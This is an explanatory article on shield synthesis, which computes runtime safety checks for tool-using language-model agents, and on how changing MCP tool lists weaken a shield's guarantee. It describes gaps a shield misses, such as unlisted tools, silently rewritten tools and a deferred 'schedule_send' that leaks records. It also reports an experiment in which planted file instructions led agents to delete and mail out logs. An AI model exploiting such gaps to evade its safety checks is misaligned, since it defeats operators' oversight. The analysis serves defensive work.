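# Shield synthesis when an agent's tools change at runtime

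## What a shield is and why it needs a fixed list of actions

A shield is a program that checks each action an automated agent proposes before it reaches the system the agent acts on, and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a breach of a safety rule. An algorithm computes the shield before the agent starts work, using the rule and a model of how the system can respond to each action, whereas a programmer writes the conditions of an ordinary filter by hand. If the model is accurate, this method mathematically guarantees that the agent cannot break the rule while the shield is running.

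Early shields guarded controllers whose designers had fixed the list of possible actions in advance. Researchers now also build shields for agents that run on large language models and act through tools. A tool is an external function, such as one that reads a file or sends an email, and a tool call is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. The tools an agent can call at a given moment form its tool set, which serves as the shield's list of actions. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard, lets agents discover and call tools that separate servers offer, and a server can add, withdraw or alter a tool after the operator has finished the shield.

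### Origins

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea for hardware designs too complex to verify in full. One example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The real controller may combine car sensors, pedestrian buttons and timing algorithms, but the shield only has to enforce a few rules, such as never giving both roads a green light at once. Some older techniques for enforcing rules at runtime halted the offending program. A traffic light cannot halt, so the shield corrects the output within the same time step, and leaves it alone when no rule is at risk of being broken.

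In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, published at AAAI 2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Their shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterward. The second approach works even with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield.

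### States, actions and the game

A language-model agent reads a task, then repeatedly proposes a tool call and receives the result until it ends the task. The transcript grows without limit, but a shield needs a finite description of the situation. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) therefore reduces the transcript to a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer selects, such as whether the agent has write permission. Each combination of these facts is a state.

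The actions need a similar reduction, because the arguments of a tool call can take infinitely many values. Baheri and Wei use a finite catalogue of call types, in which one tool can appear several times if its arguments matter for safety. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the actions coarse and leaves the arguments to a separate solver. Its shield can permit a flight booking in general while the solver rejects business class for a traveller with no urgent reason to fly.

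Shields of this kind enforce safety rules, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired by later events. An example is "Never send data outside after reading confidential records." The rule "Close the link eventually" is not a safety rule because an observer can never conclude that the agent has broken it, but adding a deadline would make it one.

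The model then consists of a finite set of states S, a finite list of actions A, and, for every state s and action a, the set T(s, a) of states that can come next. A state is safe if the agent has not yet broken the rule. T(s, a) can have several members because the result of a call often depends on things outside the agent's control. For example, a server may time out, or a document may turn out to hold confidential data. The theory treats this uncertainty as a game in which the agent picks an action a, the environment picks any member of T(s, a), and play continues without end. The agent wins if play never leaves the safe states. The real environment need not be hostile, but treating it as an opponent makes the guarantee cover every outcome in the model, however rare. Baheri and Wei use a weaker guarantee. They estimate from logs how likely each outcome is and keep the probability of harm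 during a task below a chosen ceiling.

A shield has to plan ahead in this game, as Alshiekh and colleagues show with a 100-litre water tank. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second, and there may be no outflow. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield blocks the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is still safe, but three seconds of inflow could fill the tank, and the controller would not be allowed to close the valve sooner.

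### The winning region

The winning region W is the largest set of safe states in which every state s has at least one action a in A whose possible outcomes all lie in the set, so that T(s, a) ⊆ W. An agent in W can therefore stay there forever, whatever the environment does. There is a single largest set because the union of any two sets with this property also has it.

To compute W, the algorithm starts with all the safe states and repeatedly discards those in which the agent cannot be sure of remaining:

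W₀ = the set of safe states

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wᵢ : T(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ for at least one a ∈ A }

The procedure stops at the first round that discards nothing, and W is the set of states that remain. It always ends, because S is finite and every earlier round discards at least one state. The first round discards states where every action has some outcome that breaks the rule. Each later round discards states where every action has some outcome that either breaks the rule or leads to a state already discarded. The environment can therefore force a violation within n actions from any state discarded in round n. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) use this standard loop to build their shields in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*.

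With W in hand, the shield is one line long. It allows action a in state s exactly when T(s, a) ⊆ W.

Safety follows by induction. If the agent starts in W and takes only allowed actions, every next state is also in W, which contains only safe states. From a state outside W, the environment can force a violation, so *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) restricts its guarantee to runs that begin in winning states.

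A program that blocks every action is safe, so a shield needs two more properties to be useful. Corsi and colleagues define both for controllers, by which they mean maps from situations to sets of permitted actions. A controller is non-blocking if every finite run that it permits extends to an infinite one, so the agent always has a permitted action. The shield built from W is non-blocking because every state in W has at least one suitable action. A safe controller is maximally permissive if every other safe controller permits only a subset of what it permits. The shield is also maximally permissive, because if T(s, a) has a member outside W, the environment can move to that state after a and then force a violation, so any safe controller has to block a. For a safety rule that can be kept at all, exactly one controller is both non-blocking and maximally permissive. This does not hold for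 other kinds of rules, such as a requirement that the agent eventually finish its task.

However, a shield's permissiveness is relative to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible by constructing a system that fits the model and in which the blocked action could lead to a violation. In the actual system, that action may be safe. A model that includes impossible outcomes therefore makes the shield restrict the agent more than necessary, but the operator loses the guarantee if the model omits a possible outcome.

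### An agent that opens share links

The following example is invented and small enough to check by hand. An office agent has five tools. `read_records` fetches confidential customer records, `send_external` sends a message outside the company, `open_link` creates a public link to a folder of brochures, `close_link` shuts that link, and `wait` does nothing. The operator sets two rules.

- Rule 1: after the agent has read confidential records, it sends nothing outside.
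- Rule 2: after the agent has opened a link, it closes the link within two further calls.

The folder contains no customer records, so opening a link does not count as sending under Rule 1. Linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events, expresses both rules compactly. With G for "now and at every later step" and X for "at the next step", they are:

G(`read_records` → G ¬`send_external`)

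G(`open_link` → X(`close_link` ∨ X `close_link`))

Published shields enforce both kinds of rule. Anand and colleagues forbid all flight bookings on a route once a distance check has returned less than 500 km. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) requires a drone to leave a restricted zone within two time steps.

For Rule 1, the shield has to track whether the agent has read the records. The state is tainted if it has and clean if it hasn't. For Rule 2, the shield has to track whether a link is open and, if so, whether two calls or one remain for closing it. Combining the two possibilities for Rule 1 with the three for Rule 2 gives six safe states. The model also has a single violation state, which it can never leave. Humphrey and colleagues build the specification for their drone in the same way, with one small automaton for each rule and then the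 product of them all.

The calls move the agent between these states as follows.

- `read_records` turns clean into tainted, permanently.
- `send_external` leads to the violation state if the agent is tainted.
- `open_link` starts the count at two calls left if no link is open.
- `close_link` returns the agent to "no link", and does nothing if no link is open.
- While a link is open, every call other than `close_link` uses up one of the remaining calls. With one call left, any such call leads to the violation state.

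Calling `open_link` while a link is already open has no effect except to use up a call. A proposed call that the shield blocks never reaches a server and uses up nothing. An idle agent counts as calling `wait`, so it cannot avoid Rule 2 by doing nothing. For now, we assume that every call has exactly one outcome.

W₀ consists of the six safe states. In each of them `close_link` leads to "no link" with the same record status, which is again a safe state. The first round therefore discards nothing, and all six states are winning. The allowed calls are those that avoid the violation state:

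| State | Allowed calls | Blocked calls |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no link | all five | none |
| Clean, two calls left | all five | none |
| Clean, one call left | `close_link` | the other four |
| Tainted, no link | `read_records`, `open_link`, `close_link`, `wait` | `send_external` |
| Tainted, two calls left | `read_records`, `open_link`, `close_link`, `wait` | `send_external` |
| Tainted, one call left | `close_link` | the other four |

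The shield allows twenty of the thirty combinations of state and call. The second row shows how permissive it is. The shield lets the agent read confidential records while a public link is open, which a cautious programmer might forbid. It does so because neither rule forbids the reading itself and the agent can still close the link with its next call. An operator who objects to this can add a third rule.

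In this version the iteration discards no states. Suppose instead that the environment can make `close_link` time out, which leaves the link open and still counts as a call. In the two states with one call left, every call can now lead to the violation state, so the first round discards both. In the two states with two calls left, every call can then lead to a discarded state, so the second round discards those as well. The third round changes nothing, because an agent with no open link can `wait`. W now contains only the two states without an open link, and the shield blocks `open_link` in both. Opening a link breaks no rule at that moment, but the shield has to block it because two time-outs in a row would leave the link open past its deadline, and no later decision by the agent could prevent that.

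### Where the list of actions enters

Every stage of this computation uses the list A. The rules refer to specific actions on it; Rule 1's formula mentions only `read_records` and `send_external`. The model T needs an entry for every state paired with every action, so someone has to know what each action can do before the computation starts. The iteration checks whether a condition holds "for at least one a ∈ A", so whether a state belongs to W depends on which actions are on the list. In the example, the two states with one call left are winning only because `close_link` is on the list. The finished shield is a table whose entries are subsets of A.

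The published constructions depend on a fixed list of actions. Alshiekh and colleagues use the agent's action set as the system player's alphabet of moves. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a shield that acts before the agent as a function from states to subsets of the action set, and a shield that acts after the agent as a function from a state and an action to an action. Baheri and Wei's synthesis algorithm starts by permitting every action in every state, then removes one action at a time until the risk is low enough. Most of this work happens before the agent runs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a computation done once, before training. Anand and colleagues build one shield for each pair of rule manual and tool schema (the definition of the available tools) and reuse it for every task.

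A shield can be reused with a different agent because its guarantee holds for every way of choosing among the listed actions, and the proof doesn't depend on how the agent works. Corsi and colleagues state the requirement for every learned controller, and add that any unverified controller can take that role. Baheri and Wei tested this with language models. They built a shield from the logs of a scripted agent in a simulated file system, then ran seven controllers behind it: the scripted agent, and three sizes of the open-weights model Qwen2.5, each at two settings of randomness. In about three episodes out of ten, a file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the worst controller did harm in 84.7 per cent of its episodes. With it, none of the seven did harm in any of 1,050 episodes. The experiment illustrates that the guarantee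 doesn't depend on the agent, but it is weak evidence about usefulness in real offices, because the simulation has only five tools besides a command to stop and the largest model has 7 billion parameters.

According to Baheri and Wei, that independence holds only while the environment, interface, permissions, abstraction and notion of harm all stay the same. Under those conditions, an operator can replace the language model without recomputing anything. A new tool changes the interface, so the guarantee does not extend to it.

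The shield needs a fixed list because the allowing condition is defined only for actions in A. For a tool b outside A, T(s, b) has no value, so "T(s, b) ⊆ W" is neither true nor false. Alshiekh and colleagues do handle environment behavior that their model excludes. In that case the game moves to a state that counts as won for the system, since the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. But the game has no move for an action outside A. Suppose the office agent acquired a sixth tool that posts files to an outside website, and used it after reading the customer records. A person would call that a breach of Rule 1, but the formula would remain true because `send_external` never ran. Whether such a call goes through depends on how the surrounding software treats a tool with no entry in the shield's table, which the proof does not cover.

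## How agents gain, lose and change tools after deployment

The office agent could gain its sixth tool without anyone at the company installing anything, because the agent's software fetches tool definitions from outside servers while the agent runs. A shield's list of actions is therefore copied from lists that other people maintain.

### Listing, calling and announcing

In the Model Context Protocol specification, the software that runs the agent contains a client that connects to a server. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool it offers. A definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format that lists the arguments the tool accepts. A server may add an output format and annotations that hint at how the tool behaves. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

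The client then places the definitions in the model's context so that the model can choose a tool and write the arguments. The first version of the Model Context Protocol, from November 2024, uses a tool called `get_weather` as an example. The model proposes a call with the location "New York", the client sends the name and the argument to the server in a `tools/call` request, and the server returns the weather, 72°F and partly cloudy. The client passes the result back to the model. A shield would act between the model's proposal and the client's request.

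The specification recommends but doesn't require that a server announce changes to its tools with a `notifications/tools/list_changed` notice, so a server can change its tools silently and still comply. The notice doesn't identify the tool that changed, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the previous one.

A tool's name does not reliably identify the tool. Names are supposed to be unique within one server, but two connected servers may both offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that clients add a prefix to tell such tools apart, but warns that the names servers give themselves can collide too. A call also carries no version number for the tool. The example call in the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the latest release candidate contains the tool's name, the arguments, the protocol version and client details, but nothing that identifies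 the definition the model read. If the server's developer has rewritten the tool since the client fetched the list, a call to the same name runs the new version.

### The revision of 28 July 2026

The Model Context Protocol site lists the revision of 28 July 2026 as the current version. Under the previous revision, from November 2025, a client using the protocol over the web began with a handshake. The server replied with a session number, which the client had to attach to every later request. This tied the client to one running copy of the server. The new revision removes the handshake and the session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer. A server that has to remember something between calls returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument. In an office agent built this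 way, `open_link` would return an identifier for the link and `close_link` would take it as an argument.

The new specification also restricts how a server's tool list may vary. The list may change over time, but it must not differ from one connection to another or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. It may still depend on the client's credentials, so a server can offer administrators more tools than it offers other staff. Two agents with the same credentials should therefore receive the same list from the same server at the same moment, and one shield can serve both. However, a shield computed from an ordinary employee's list may not cover an administrator's agent.

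Every list must now carry a freshness time in milliseconds, called `ttlMs`. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) proposed it partly because many clients and servers have trouble keeping open the long-lived connections that notices need. If the value is 300,000, the client should treat the list as fresh for five minutes from when it arrives. After that the list is stale, and the client should fetch it again the next time it needs it. A value of 0 makes the list stale at once.

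McCaffrey calls the freshness time an "estimate, not a guarantee". A server may change its tools before the time runs out, and a client may keep using a stale list if it cannot reach the server. If a client fetches a list at 9:00 with a freshness time of five minutes and the server changes a tool at 9:01, the client can use the old definition until 9:05 without breaking the protocol, unless it learns of the change some other way. Stale lists also make it harder to switch shields safely in the middle of a task.

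A malicious server could set a very long freshness time. McCaffrey considers the risk minimal because clients may ignore the value and fetch the list again if they suspect a change. But a client needs some reason to suspect one, and the official Python software kit for the Model Context Protocol follows the value by default. According to its documentation, the client stores lists and reuses them for repeated requests without contacting the server.

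Servers may also deliver long tool lists in pages. Each page has its own freshness time, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that the pages agree. If the tools change while the client is fetching, the combined list can contain duplicates or gaps, and it may not match what the server offered at any one moment. McCaffrey advises a client that needs a consistent list to start again from the first page. An operator needs a consistent list before computing a shield.

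Under the Model Context Protocol, notices of tool changes now go only to clients that subscribe by sending a `subscriptions/listen` request with `toolsListChanged` set to true. The server's first message on the stream lists the kinds of notice it has agreed to send, so a client can tell at once if it will receive none about tools. If no client has subscribed, announcing a change has no effect, according to the protocol's Python guide to subscriptions. The stream also doesn't reach clients that use an older revision of the protocol. According to the protocol's *Subscriptions* guide for PHP, a notice queued for such a client over HTTP waits until the client next sends a request.

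### Clients that ignored notices, and good reasons to change tools

A notice only helps if the client acts on it. A user of the command-line version of Cursor, a coding agent, reported in the forum thread *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session* that the program ignored notices. The user's test server started with one tool, `trigger_refresh`. Calling it made the server add a second tool, `hello_world`, and send the notice, but `hello_world` stayed unavailable until the user restarted the session. The user reported the same behavior in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These are user reports about particular versions, and the companies may have fixed the problem since.

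Another participant in the thread called this a failure to conform to the protocol, but could find no instruction in the specification for clients to fetch the list again. McCaffrey's proposal adds one, under which a notice invalidates the stored list and the client should fetch it again even if its freshness period has not ended.

An agent whose client ignores notices of tool changes never sees new tools, which is inconvenient but safe. If the server has withdrawn a tool, the agent's calls to it fail. If the server has altered a tool but kept its name and input format, the calls succeed, but the model chose them based on an outdated description.

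The thread also gives legitimate reasons for a server to change its tools mid-task. A server may offer only a `login` tool at first and add the user's own tools after login. Another may check the user's project type and add matching tools, such as tools for Rails, a framework for building websites. A third may start with a single tool for discovering others and add those when the agent asks for them. All three save space in the model's context, since every tool definition takes up part of it. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, obtained tool lists from 195 working servers and found a median of eight tools per server and a maximum of 300.

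The July revision permits only some of these changes. Tools can still appear after login, because the client then presents new credentials and the tool list may depend on them. A server that adds tools for one connection after inspecting the user's project now breaks the rule against varying the list by connection. A server that adds tools because the agent called a discovery tool also breaks the rules, as the forum user's test server would.

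The agent's own software can achieve the same saving by fetching the whole list and showing the model only part of it. This suits a shield much better, because the operator can compute the shield over the whole list in advance. A tool the model first sees halfway through a task then already has an entry in the shield's table.

Agents also gain tools when a user connects another server, and lose them when a server goes offline. A server that has gone offline can't send a notice about it.

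### How often servers change

Most of the evidence on how often servers change comes from the official registry, a public catalogue in which developers publish servers under fixed names. An entry contains a short description, a version number, and the packages to install or the web address where the server runs. The registry's format has no place for tool definitions, and Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found none in 72,606 version records. A developer can therefore replace every tool on a server without changing its registry entry.

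Afsar counted 16,548 servers in the registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August. In that time, the share available only as remote services rose from 42.6 to 49.7 per cent. The developer of a remote server can change its code without any action by the user, whereas a locally installed copy changes only when the user's machine fetches a new version.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 observations of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, during which it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. In all, 19,099 different names appeared. Bharti computed a fingerprint of every entry at every observation and counted an entry as changed if its fingerprint differed from the one at the start of the period. Of the entries present at the start of a 30-day period, 11.9 per cent changed before its end. Three non-overlapping periods gave 11.4, 11.9 and 12.3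 per cent. The short description changed in only 3.3 per cent of entries over 30 days.

A few servers account for most of the changes. Among entries that Bharti followed for at least ten intervals between observations, three-quarters never changed, and the busiest 5 per cent produced 61 per cent of all changes. This makes it easy to overestimate how quickly a catalogue goes out of date. On a median day, 1.465 per cent of entries changed. Compounding that rate over 30 days gives

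1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8 per cent,

which is three times the measured figure. The formula treats each day's changes as if they fell on a fresh random selection of servers, when in fact the same servers change again and again.

The average rate of change is of little use to an individual operator because rates vary widely between servers. An agent connected to a few established servers may go for months without a change in any of their entries. But 350 servers changed at least ten times during the study, or at least once every nine days on average. New servers change the most. In one group that Bharti followed for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 by the tenth.

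The registry's closest evidence about tools is the tool count that some developers state in their server's description. Bharti found such counts for 861 servers. These counts rose 248 times and fell 17 times, and one rose from 8 to 27 in a single day. Bharti did not check them against the servers' live tool lists. If they are roughly right, servers add tools far more often than they withdraw them.

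Kraishan compared successive versions of each server, instead of successive dates, in an August 2026 snapshot of the registry. The snapshot contained 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Of those with several versions, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, packages or web address between versions. Kraishan calls a change silent if every identifier stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed, and 40.6 per cent of the servers had made at least one such change. A smaller group of 370 servers (4.2 per cent) had moved to a different host while keeping their name.

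Kraishan's count of silent changes includes every rewritten description, even a correction to a text that the registry limits to 100 characters, and 36.4 per cent of the servers had rewritten theirs. The moves to another host are more worrying for a shield's operator, because the agent's calls may now go to a machine that nobody at the company has assessed. Kraishan expects that most of the 370 moves were routine migrations, but notes that neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

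For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) gathered candidate web addresses from eleven sources, including code repositories, certificate logs and internet-wide scanners, and tried to open a protocol connection to each. On 21 July 2026, 464 servers answered. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6 per cent) did not answer.

Padilla concludes that developers put servers online and take them down casually, without a security review. The method probably exaggerates the turnover, because it counts a server that timed out on the later scan as gone. The number of confirmed servers also rose from 140 to 464 in the three days before it fell to 296, which suggests that some of the variation comes from the scanning itself. But for an agent that needs to close a link, an hour's outage can do as much damage as a permanent shutdown.

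### Why the percentages differ

The studies count different servers, over different periods, and mean different things by a change.

| Study | Servers counted | What counts as a change | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | Entries present at the start of the period | Any difference in the registry entry | 30 days | 11.9% |
| Kraishan | 8,900 servers with several versions | A different description, package or web address | Up to 11 months | 51.1% |
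| Kraishan | The same 8,900 servers | A move to a different host | Up to 11 months | 4.2% |
| Padilla | 464 servers that answered on 21 July | No answer on 24 July | 3 days | 41.6% |

Much of the gap between Bharti's 11.9 per cent and Kraishan's 51.1 per cent comes from their different denominators. Kraishan's percentages leave out 12,743 servers that have only one version and so no earlier version to compare. Of all 21,643 servers, about 21 per cent changed something, 17 per cent changed something silently and 1.7 per cent moved to another host. Bharti's figure rises to 19.1 per cent after 89 days, although Bharti considers this trend weak because it rests on a few overlapping groups. With these adjustments the two studies roughly agree, but some of the agreement may be coincidence, since Kraishan's data go back to September 2025 and Bharti's fingerprints cover the whole entry.

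Bharti found only 133 servers missing from the registry at the end of the study, or 0.7 per cent of the final total. Most names that vanished came back, and 43 of the 778 returns that Bharti recorded came with a changed entry. Padilla, by contrast, lost two servers in five within three days. Both results can be right, because an entry can stay in the registry long after its server has stopped working, and many of the addresses Padilla tested came from other sources.

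Afsar drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the registry and tried once to start each one, without repairing any or supplying credentials. Of these, 150 (37.5 per cent) failed to connect, and another 53 needed credentials. A package that fails to start may never have worked, so this result is weak evidence of how often working servers disappear, although Afsar presents it as consistent with Padilla's disappearance rate.

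None of these figures measures how often the tools themselves change. Padilla's testing software comes closest: it fetches a server's tool list twice, the second time after 30 seconds or after calling a tool, and flags servers whose tool names or input formats changed without a notice. However, Padilla's table of results combines these cases with hidden instructions in tool descriptions, in a category that covers 47 of the 414 servers tested. Thirty seconds is also too short to catch most ordinary updates. An operator who wants to know how often a particular agent's tools change would have to save its servers' tool lists and compare them over weeks or months.

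## What adding, removing or altering a tool does to a finished shield

Each change a server makes to its tools adds a tool, removes one, or alters a tool's behavior while keeping its name. The effect of each change on a finished shield follows from the definition of the winning region. The proofs below are elementary and do not come from a published paper.

Let W(A) be the winning region for a list of actions A, the largest set of safe states in which the agent always has an action that keeps it there. Suppose the list grows from A to A′ and the old actions behave as before. Every state in W(A) has an action that keeps the agent in W(A), and that action is also on the longer list. W(A) therefore meets the condition for A′ as well, and W(A′), as the largest set that meets it, must contain W(A):

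A ⊆ A′ implies W(A) ⊆ W(A′).

Adding a tool can enlarge the winning region but never shrink it. Removing a tool can shrink the region but never enlarge it.

### Adding a tool

If a server adds a tool b and the operator keeps the old shield and blocks b everywhere, the agent has the same choices as before. Every state in W(A) still has an allowed call, and every allowed call leads to a state in W(A). The old shield therefore remains safe and non-blocking, even if b makes a larger region available.

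A shield can be safe without using the largest region. *SAT-Based Synthesis Methods for Safety Specs* (2013) gives three sufficient conditions for turning a set of states into a safe strategy: the set contains every initial state, it contains only safe states, and the player can force the game to stay inside it. *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* (2019) uses the term "winning set" for any set with these properties. The old region still meets all three conditions after tool b is added, because the agent can stay inside it without using b.

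The operator can often do better than blocking b everywhere. The shield can allow b in any state s of W(A) where T(s, b) ⊆ W(A). Every outcome of the call then leaves the agent in a state where the old shield already works, so the induction that proves safety still holds. This one-step admission test takes a single pass over W(A), looking up what b can do in each state, and needs no new iteration.

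If the operator extends Rule 1 to cover posting, the tool that posts files to an outside website passes the test in two of the six states, the same two in which the shield allows `send_external`. In the first, the agent is clean and no link is open, so posting changes nothing that the shield tracks. In the second, the agent is clean and has two calls left to close a link, and posting uses up one of them but leads to a state that is still in W. With one call left, posting would break Rule 2, and in the tainted states it would break Rule 1.

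The admission test loses nothing here, because W already contained all six safe states and could not grow. Whenever W(A′) = W(A), it produces the same shield as a full computation.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it by combining their capabilities, because it requires two of them at once. In the office example, reading customer records or sending a message outside breaks no rule, but an agent with both tools can leak the records. This is compatible with the earlier result because Spera considers everything a set of capabilities makes reachable, including harms, which grows with each addition. The winning region contains the states from which a shield can still prevent harm, and an extra tool cannot make prevention harder if the shield can block the tool.

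Spera found such joint dependencies in 42.6 per cent of 900 multi-tool task records from two public benchmarks. That figure measures how often tools depend on each other, not how often a combination does harm, but it is a good reason not to judge tools one at a time. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that passes every per-tool permission check while it reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary out. The admission test also examines one tool at a time, but its result depends on the state. An agent that has read the records stays tainted after summarising them, so the shield still blocks it from sending the summary.

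### Removing a tool

Suppose a server withdraws a tool c, and the operator deletes c from every row of the old table. Each remaining call still leads to a state in W(A), so none of them breaks a rule. But where c was the only entry in a row, the agent has no allowed call left, and in the share-link example even doing nothing breaks Rule 2.

The operator can also check in one pass through these rows whether the shield has to be recomputed. If every row for W(A) keeps at least one entry, the region is unchanged, because W(A) still meets the condition for the shorter list. If c was the only entry in some row, no remaining action keeps the agent inside W(A) from that state, so the region must shrink.

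In the share-link table, `close_link` is the only entry in two rows, and no other tool is the only entry in any row. The office agent could therefore lose any one of `read_records`, `send_external` or `open_link` and keep the whole region. The operator should check the loss of all of a server's tools together, because they all become unavailable when the server goes offline. If two servers each offered a tool for closing links, the agent could lose either tool and keep the whole region, but not both.

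Here is the computation without `close_link`. It again starts from the six safe states.

- The first round discards the two states with one call left, because each of the four remaining calls breaks a rule.
- The second round discards the two states with two calls left. From there, sending while tainted breaks Rule 1, and every other call leads to a state that the first round discarded.
- The third round discards nothing, because an agent with no open link can `wait`.

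| State | Allowed with all five tools | Allowed without `close_link` |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no link | all five | `read_records`, `send_external`, `wait` |
| Clean, two calls left | all five | state outside W |
| Clean, one call left | `close_link` | state outside W |
| Tainted, no link | `read_records`, `open_link`, `close_link`, `wait` | `read_records`, `wait` |
| Tainted, two calls left | `read_records`, `open_link`, `close_link`, `wait` | state outside W |
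| Tainted, one call left | `close_link` | state outside W |

Now that the server has withdrawn `close_link`, the shield must block `open_link`, because opening a link leads out of the new region. If the operator only deletes `close_link` from the old table, the agent can still open a link and make one more call. It then reaches a row with no entries, and the next step breaks Rule 2.

The effect of removing a tool also depends on when it is removed. If no link is open when `close_link` is removed, the recomputed shield can keep both rules forever. If a link is open and one call is left to close it, no shield can prevent a violation, because a shield only chooses among the calls the agent can make and all of them break the rule. With two calls left, the violation can be delayed by at most one call. Only something outside the tool set, such as an employee who closes the link by hand, can then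 prevent it.

Baheri and Wei rule out empty rows by always including in the catalogue a HALT action that hands control to a human, and by assuming that halting leads to a safe end from every state where no harm has yet occurred. This assumption suits harms that only an action can cause, such as deleting a database, but not rules with deadlines, because an office agent that halts with a public link open leaves it open until the human acts.

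Research on controllers that lose options predates agents with plug-in tools. *Quantitative Reductions and Vertex-Ranked Infinite Games* (2018) studies safety games with faults, in which the system may carry out the controller's chosen action wrongly or not at all, and strategies that tolerate a given number of faults. In the share-link example, if `close_link` can fail at most once per link, the agent may open a link as long as its next call tries to close it, since it can try again if that call fails. But a withdrawn tool is like one that fails every time, so no number of tries is enough.

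### The same change in reverse

Suppose instead that the agent starts with four tools and its server adds `close_link` later. The old region contains the two states without an open link, and the old shield blocks `open_link` in both. In those states `close_link` does nothing, so the admission test allows it. But `open_link` still leads outside the old region, so the shield keeps blocking it even though the agent now has a tool for closing links.

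If the operator recomputes W over all five tools, W grows from two states to six and the shield allows `open_link` whenever no link is open. The admission test cannot produce this result, because it only decides where to allow the new tool, and this result requires changing where an old tool is allowed.

Whether a shield patched in this way interferes minimally depends on which published definition is used. Corsi and colleagues count an intervention as necessary if the blocked action could take the system outside the shield's own domain. The patched shield meets this definition because `open_link` would leave the shield's two-state region. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) defines a minimally interfering shield as one that blocks only actions that would make the rule impossible to guarantee. The patched shield fails this definition because an agent with `close_link` can open a link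 and still keep Rule 2. An operator who checks a patched shield only against its own region will therefore find no needless blocking.

Not every new tool justifies a fresh computation. A new tool cannot enlarge the region if, in every state, it either might break a rule at once or has possible outcomes that include all those of some existing tool. In the second case, the existing tool keeps the agent inside a region whenever the new one does. The website tool is an example, because `wait` is at least as safe in every state. Tools that enlarge a region tend to undo something, for example by closing a link, revoking a permission or cancelling a payment.

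### Altering a tool

When a developer rewrites a tool a and keeps its name, the tool's outcomes change from T(s, a) to some T′(s, a), but the shield's table still contains results computed from T. The change in effect removes one tool and adds another with the same name, so the winning region may shrink, grow, or lose some states and gain others.

The old guarantee lapses because it applied only to T. An operator who knows T′ can still check whether the old shield remains safe and non-blocking. By the same induction as before, it does if T′(s, a) ⊆ W(A) in every state s of W(A) where the table allows a. This check may pass even if the rewritten tool has outcomes that the old one lacked.

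Suppose a new version of `close_link` emails the link's owner for approval and closes the link only if the owner agrees in time. A call can now use up a step and leave the link open. This matches the earlier model in which `close_link` could time out, so W again shrinks to the two states without an open link. The old table still allows `open_link`, and with one call left it allows only `close_link`, which may now break Rule 2.

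A change to `open_link` could be worse. In the model, the shared folder holds only brochures. If the developer changes the default folder to one that also holds customer records, each call to `open_link` publishes those records. The shield's decisions do not change, because its table still contains the old outcomes. Calls to the altered tool still succeed, so the operator may not learn that T has changed until something goes wrong.

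### What the addition result assumes

The proof for added tools assumes that the existing tools behave as before. Blocking the new tool does not guarantee this, because the same release may also rewrite an existing tool such as `close_link`. The operator then has to handle an alteration as well as an addition.

The admission test also assumes that the old state variables can describe what the new tool does. Suppose a new tool, `schedule_send`, tells the mail server to send every message in the drafts folder at the end of the day. When a clean agent calls it, nothing leaves the company immediately. The call doesn't change which of the six states the agent is in, so the test admits it. The agent then reads customer records and drafts a reply that quotes them. The mail server sends the draft that evening, so the agent has broken Rule 1 without calling `send_external`.

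The operator can repair this by adding a yes-or-no fact, "a message is pending", which doubles the number of safe states to twelve before any iteration. The outcomes of old tools change too, since reading records is now dangerous while a message is pending, so the operator must recompute the shield.

Baheri and Wei make a similar assumption in probabilistic form. Given the current facts and the action, the probability of each next state must not depend on the rest of the transcript. They tested this on logs from their file-system sandbox. With all their facts included, none of the 15 state-action pairs they could test showed a dependence on earlier events. When they removed the fact that records whether the agent has confirmation, 4 of 7 pairs did.

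Baheri and Wei also calculated that if the history can shift the outcome probabilities of every call by one percentage point, the bound on harm over a ten-call task rises by up to ten percentage points. They caution that their test can refute a choice of facts but cannot prove it adequate. The test does not help with a new tool, because no logs exist for it.

Finally, the rules must cover the new tool's effects. If the operator doesn't extend Rule 1 to the website tool, the computation finishes normally and the proof is valid, but it proves a weaker property than the operator intended.

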